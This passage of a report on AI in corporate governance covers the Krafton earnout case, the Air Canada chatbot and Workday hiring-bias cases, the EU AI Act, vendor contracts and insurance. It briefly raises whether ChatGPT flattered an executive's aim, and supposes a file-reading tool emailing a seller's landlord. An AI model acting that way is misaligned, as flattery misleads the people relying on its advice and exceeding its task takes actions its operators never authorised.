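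Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It falsely stated on the studio's websites that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game. It also blocked the studio from publishing on Steam, the main online shop for its games. On 1 July it dismissed all three leaders, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. During the case, Krafton dropped that reason and offered others, which the court found to be pretexts.

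In March 2026 the judge, Vice Chancellor Will, held that Krafton had broken the contract. She restored Gill as the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time he had been out of the job. She left open, for a second phase of the case, whether Krafton's actions had wrongfully reduced the earnout and whether it owes damages.

ChatGPT does not appear to have fabricated anything that contributed to this failure. Its first answer matched Park's warning, and the lawsuit she predicted came within six weeks. Kim had the right answer from both, but he moved from asking whether Krafton could escape the earnout to asking how to put pressure on the studio. A truthful tool cannot protect a company from an executive who keeps asking until he gets answers that serve a plan he already favours.

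Bell quotes lawyers who think the episode may also illustrate sycophancy. The evidence is mixed, because ChatGPT's first answer was one Kim did not want, but the later strategy seems to have accepted his aim. Asking for the strongest case for simply paying the earnout might have helped, just as the manufacturer requires a case against its own purchase.

Kim also told Park that being a pushover would breach his duty as a director. That seems to misunderstand the duty of care. Under rules like Delaware's, a director who takes advice and honestly decides to honour an expensive contract would be unlikely to be held liable. But Krafton is a South Korean company, and the case was about breach of contract. The court did not rule on whether Kim had breached his duties to Krafton.

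### Chats and minutes as evidence

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat with the first answer. The court learned of that answer anyway, because he had complained about it to Park on Slack. A record of the later strategy survived because he had shared it with another executive.

In *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger write that the court used the chats as evidence of Krafton's motives. In their view, the decision sets no new legal standard for using AI but is a warning to companies that legal privilege may not protect such conversations. Privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of court, usually covers what a lawyer tells an executive about how to escape a contract, but the executive may have to hand over a chatbot's answer to the same question.

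*The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to treat AI chats like emails and keep them once a court could require them. The manufacturer's log of its deal team's requests could therefore help or harm it. A request to find reasons for paying $400 million would look bad beside a valuation of $371 million, but a request to list everything wrong with the deal would help to show that the team had looked for problems. If a lawsuit seems likely, the company secretary has to suspend any routine deletion.

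AI tools can now record and transcribe every word of a board meeting. Bell worries that directors will speak less frankly if shareholders' lawyers might later read the transcript. One vendor addresses this by letting the board delete the transcript after turning it into minutes. Good minutes should record the main points of discussion but do not need to report who said what. They should also give the reasons for the decision, which belong in the decision record too, because even a full transcript can leave it unclear why the board voted to buy.

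### Whether the law should change

Legal scholars disagree about whether directors need new rules for AI. Passador and Montagnani propose a heightened duty of AI care. There are reasonable arguments for stricter rules: directors often cannot follow how a tool reached its answer, a single flaw can affect many decisions at once, and a board cannot tell from a general instruction to take reasonable care how many claims to check.

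Petrin argues that existing duties are flexible enough. Courts already allow decision-makers to consider an algorithm's output if they do not follow it mechanically. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court accepted a risk score in criminal sentencing provided it stayed advisory. The Australian government took a similar approach to Petrin's in its national AI plan of December 2025, which relies mainly on existing laws that apply whatever the technology.

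One advantage of existing duties is that they already demand more care when more is at stake, so directors must take far more care over a $400 million purchase than over a stationery order. A stricter duty that applied only to AI could also distort decisions. If directors faced a tougher test for using a tool that misses 3% of clauses than for using tired lawyers who miss 20%, cautious boards would choose the lawyers.

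The weakness of Petrin's position is that boards may wait years for guidance. Petrin acknowledges that judges have said very little about directors' duties and AI, and suggests looking at how courts treat companies whose AI harms outsiders. Regulators could help boards sooner, without creating a new duty, by publishing a list of expected steps, such as independent checks of material claims.

Some writers go further and suggest that directors may have a duty to use AI, based on their duty to be informed. If a tool makes important information easy to obtain, that information becomes reasonably available, and a board that decides without it may be careless. Petrin thinks boards could be expected to use AI for a task once doing so is common and clearly produces much better results or real savings. Risk management and compliance are likely to be among the first such tasks.

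Suppose lawyers working alone find 80% of change-of-ownership clauses and lawyers using a tool find 97%. If one target in ten has such a clause, and missing it would cost the buyer $40 million, the tool lowers the expected loss by 0.1 × 0.17 × $40 million = $680,000 per purchase. A board that refused to spend $50,000 on the tool would need a good explanation. No similar calculation is possible for forecasts of merger savings, because nobody has shown that AI makes those forecasts more accurate.

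The legal scholar O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, expects courts to ask whether directors used every potentially valuable AI tool before deciding. Bell considers it too prescriptive to expect boards to consult everything AI could find online. A board can always find more information, but under time pressure it has to ask whether it has enough that is reliable. The experiments on human judgement also give reason for caution, because people with AI sometimes did worse than people or AI alone. A duty to use AI would make sense only for tasks that the company's own staff do better with the tool.

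Directors could face a conflict between the two duties. Bell cites the scholars Locke and Bird, who describe a board that refuses to use a predictive tool because it cannot judge how the tool works. The refusal protects the directors' independence, but it may deprive the company of useful information. The directors can avoid this conflict by testing the tool first, because they can judge how often it is right without understanding how it works.

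Petrin expects the problem to change as AI improves. If tools eventually make most decisions better than people do, it may no longer make sense to ask whether a particular director used good judgement. Courts could then hold the company responsible for its systems as a whole, and managers would answer mainly for setting up and supervising them. That might give managers less reason to object to a bad purchase.

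### AI systems with a vote

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board in 2025. Most earlier "AI directors" had less power than the headlines suggested. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, but Bell explains that it was only an observer.

Many countries would not allow an AI system to become a director. Australian law requires a director to be an individual aged at least 18, and Delaware accepts only natural persons. Australian law also recognises "shadow directors", people or companies that steer a board without belonging to it. Bell says a software system cannot be a shadow director either, because it is not a legal person.

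Whatever legal effect SKAI's vote has in Kazakhstan, giving an AI system a vote on a board creates an accountability problem. Suppose a board has six human directors and one AI system. The humans split three to three on a $400 million purchase, and the AI votes in favour. Three directors opposed the purchase, and the other three can say that they would have lost without the AI. The AI cast the deciding vote, but it cannot pay damages or face a ban. A court might hold the human directors responsible for giving the system that power, but it would be judging how they set up the board, not whether they had good reasons to buy.

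An AI system can have similar power without a vote. A former managing director of Deep Knowledge Ventures said that its board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions unless VITAL supported them. Bell finds it hard to reconcile this effective veto with a board's duty to decide for itself. If the manufacturer required the tool's recommendation for every purchase, its directors would keep all the votes but could no longer approve a deal they believed in if the tool had not recommended it.

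## Dividing liability between the company, the vendor and those harmed

Directors who took reasonable care seldom have to repay their company for a bad purchase. The loss stays with the company, and so with its shareholders, unless the company has a claim against someone else, such as the AI vendor, the seller or an insurer. When a decision harms an outsider, such as a customer or a job applicant, that person bears the loss first and can sue the company for compensation. The company may then try to recover the money from the vendor.

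### When a tool misinforms a customer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

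In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

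To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that this reliance caused a loss. The link to the correct page did not save Air Canada, since Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in the decision's addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

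Business Law Today notes that this is not a court decision, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024) found the ruling's analysis rather superficial. Judges elsewhere do not have to follow it, but the basic result is hard to fault. If the manufacturer buys its rival and a chatbot tells the rival's customers that current prices will hold until 2029, the manufacturer should expect to be held liable for that promise.

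The manufacturer would find it harder to use the same argument against its own vendor. A grieving customer can reasonably trust an airline's website, but a company with lawyers and accountants knows that AI tools make mistakes. Petrin describes a 2025 case in which an American court ruled for OpenAI over allegedly defamatory statements by ChatGPT. Courts have so far declined to hold developers liable merely for releasing a system that can be wrong. They have considered what warnings the developers gave and how much care they took.

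### When a vendor's tool rejects job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. He alleges that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Workday argued that employment discrimination laws do not cover a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed. The laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, so a vendor may be liable if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether the vendor does the work with people or software.

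Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor cannot be liable as their agent, apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. His surviving claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

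One objection is that agents normally work under someone's control, but employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that employers have enough control because they can end the contract, reconfigure the software, audit its results and overrule it. On this view, a vendor that scores applicants could be liable, but one that only supplies a database would not be.

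No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. The group could be very large, because Workday's software handled about 1.1 billion applications in the period. Chang says the software processed these applications, while Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, says it rejected them.

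Sellers reports that on 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused Workday permission to appeal before the case ends, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The two sides were still gathering evidence at that point.

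If the manufacturer's tool shortlists older candidates for finance director half as often as younger ones, a rejected 55-year-old could sue the manufacturer and, on Lin's reasoning, perhaps the vendor. A shareholder who lost money on the acquisition probably could not use the same argument against the vendor, because it depends on the wording of discrimination statutes. Petrin doubts that it extends further.

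### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed, and the heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Most acquisitions and strategy decisions are not on the list.

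| Decision the tool helps with | On the Annex III list? |
|---|---|
| Buying a rival, building a factory or entering a market | No |
| Closing a plant | No, but choosing which employees to dismiss is |
| Appointing a finance director | Yes, if the tool is intended for recruitment or selection |
| Promoting employees or monitoring their performance | Yes |
| Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Yes |

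The list concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not financial losses to shareholders. A tool that ranks applicants for a junior post can therefore face stricter rules than one that recommends a $400 million purchase.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that even if a manager makes the final decision, a hiring tool may still be high-risk if it heavily influences which candidates advance. Tools that do not materially influence a decision are exempt, but the European Commission does not apply this exception to a tool whose recommendations affect which candidates employers see.

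The Act calls the supplier of a system the provider. It divides the main duties as follows.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | Gives the job to people with the training and authority to do it |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
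| Information | Prepares technical documentation, and instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Follows the instructions, and informs employees and the people the decisions concern |

A deployer can become a provider without intending to. If a manufacturer takes a tool sold for reading contracts and uses it to rank job candidates, it has changed the tool's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties.

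Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that replaces its model several times a year may not keep the exemption for long.

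The EU already requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This duty applies to the acquisition tool if the manufacturer uses it in the EU.

### The company must explain, but the vendor has the evidence

A rejected candidate for finance director may ask the manufacturer why the tool ranked her ninth. The manufacturer has the ranking, but the vendor may have the records that explain it. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. This information may be spread across several firms. If one of them has since updated its part without recording the change, no one may be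 able to establish which configuration produced the ranking.

Missing evidence can decide a case. Air Canada did not show what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of about C$380 a flight. The airline's defence based on its contract terms also failed because it did not produce them. Since the airline did not explain why the evidence was missing, Rivers could assume that the evidence would not have helped it. A company could explain that its vendor has the records, but this is a weak explanation if the company could have asked for access to them before signing the contract.

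The manufacturer can deal with much of this in its contract with the vendor.

| Clause | What the manufacturer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Logs | A copy of the records behind each output, and the vendor's help in explaining them during a dispute |
| Model changes | Thirty days' notice, and the right to keep the old version until staff have repeated the tests |
| Audit rights | Access to test results, documents and staff, including those of the firm that supplies the underlying model |
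| Warranties | Promises the vendor can keep, such as retesting after every change and never reusing the deal team's questions |
| Indemnity | Repayment of what the manufacturer has to pay outsiders because of a fault in the tool |
| Liability cap | A limit high enough to matter, with exceptions for deliberate wrongdoing and misuse of data |

The company should keep its logs much longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months, because it may not learn for three years whether a purchase has failed. A vendor may reasonably refuse to promise that every memo will be correct, since it does not control what the seller puts in the data room.

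### An $80 million loss against a $500,000 cap

Suppose the manufacturer buys the rival for $371 million without having a lawyer search the data room separately. The rival makes its main product under a patent licence that the patent's owner may end if the rival changes owners. The licence was in the data room, but the vendor had changed its search software without notice, and the new version skipped very large files, including the one containing the licence. The patent's owner ends the licence, which reduces the rival's value by $80 million.

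The vendor charges $250,000 a year, and the contract caps its liability at two years' fees, or $500,000. Even if a court holds the vendor entirely responsible, the manufacturer recovers about 0.6% of its $80 million loss. The payment would be the same if the court found the vendor just 1% at fault, because 1% of the loss is $800,000, which is still above the cap.

The manufacturer could try to show that the cap does not apply, for example because the vendor deliberately hid the change. It probably has no claim against the seller, who disclosed the licence by putting it in the data room. This difficulty is typical of such errors, because a tool can only overlook documents the seller has already handed over.

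A higher cap would help only up to a point. Suppose the vendor has a 0.5% chance each year of being fully responsible for a loss like this. Raising the cap to $10 million would add 0.005 × $9.5 million = $47,500 a year to its expected costs, which it might accept for a higher fee. Raising the cap to $80 million would add $397,500 a year, which is more than the vendor charges for the tool, and a small vendor could not pay $80 million anyway.

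The manufacturer would get more from the lawyer's search. A $60,000 search that catches 80% of the clauses the tool misses would prevent an expected loss of $320,000 (0.005 × 0.8 × $80 million).

The cap works differently when the tool harms outsiders. Suppose rejected job applicants win $2 million from the manufacturer, and the vendor has promised to indemnify the manufacturer. If the cap covers the indemnity, the vendor pays $500,000 and the manufacturer pays $1.5 million. If the contract exempts the indemnity from the cap, the vendor pays the full $2 million. The applicants never signed the contract, so the cap would not limit what they could claim if they sued the vendor directly, as Mobley did. The contract might then require the manufacturer to reimburse the vendor, so the manufacturer should check for such a clause too.

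### What insurance covers

Directors' and officers' insurance pays legal costs and damages when someone sues directors over how they did their job. It might pay if shareholders sued the directors over the purchase, but it would not refund the $80 million, which is the company's own loss. Professional indemnity insurance covers firms whose clients accuse them of negligent work. The vendor's policy matters to the manufacturer because the vendor may have no other money to pay a claim, even one capped at $10 million.

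Many insurance policies do not mention AI, which leaves room for argument about what they cover. Some insurers have begun to exclude it. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced wording for directors' and professional policies that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell separate cover for AI errors. Little public evidence shows how common either approach is in 2026. In September two specialist underwriters were still discussing the industry's approach in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong in the boardroom?* (Folkard and Cornelius, 2026).

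A broad exclusion could leave directors uninsured for the decisions most likely to end in court. If shareholders sued over the acquisition, the insurer could argue that the suit arose from AI because a tool drafted the memo, even though people had checked every material statement in it. Before renewing its policy, the manufacturer should tell the insurer how it uses the tool and get a written answer on whether the policy would cover such a suit.

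### Proposals for changing who pays

Reforms to liability law would mostly help outsiders, because two companies could usually still agree on a cap between themselves. Petrin compares several approaches.

Under fault liability, the usual rule today, the harmed person has to show that someone acted wrongly, often through carelessness. This gives companies a reason to test and supervise their tools. In Britain and Canada, a company is generally at fault only if the court can attribute a particular person's wrong to it, which is difficult when an error arises from software that nobody fully understands. Petrin nevertheless thinks gaps in liability are rare, since most harm can be traced to poor design, testing, warnings or supervision. A gap remains if everyone took reasonable care and the harm was unforeseeable, or if the law requires knowledge or intent that nobody had.

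Strict liability would make a company pay for harm its AI caused even if it had been careful. The people harmed would not have to work out who made the mistake, which would help those without access to the records. But the risks of AI vary greatly, so a single rule for both self-driving cars and meeting schedulers would be hard to justify. Petrin would consider strict liability only for specific uses.

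The EU's revised product liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, let people claim for injury or property damage caused by defective software without proving carelessness. They do not cover a company's loss on an acquisition or an applicant's lost job.

Another proposal is to treat the AI system itself as the company's agent, making the company liable for the system's acts much as it is for an employee's. This goes further than *Mobley*, where the alleged agent is Workday, a company. It could close the remaining gaps, but a court would have to decide what it means for software to be careless or to intend something, and which acts were part of the software's job. If a tool instructed only to read files emails the seller's landlord, the company could argue that the tool exceeded its role.

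Legislatures could also make AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies, so that harmed people could sue the system directly. The system could pay only from assets someone had given it. A vendor might run its tool through an AI "person" with $10,000 in the bank and deny all responsibility, which is close to what Air Canada tried with its chatbot. Courts can already reach assets that an AI system controls, so Petrin sees little benefit and thinks legislatures should avoid this option.

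Petrin prefers to judge the firm as a whole. Suppose an engineer at a manufacturer knows that an AI tool marks down candidates with career gaps, and a personnel manager there knows that the manufacturer uses the tool for shortlisting, but neither knows both facts. Some American courts already combine what different employees know, so they would treat the manufacturer as knowing that its shortlisting penalised career gaps. This approach suits AI errors that result from many small decisions.

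One objection is that a company could be liable for knowing something that nobody in it understood. Managers might also take less care if only the firm had to pay. The harmed person would still need evidence of what the company did. If the company failed to produce its records without a good explanation, judges could help by inferring that the records would have hurt its case. Rivers drew this kind of inference about the fare.
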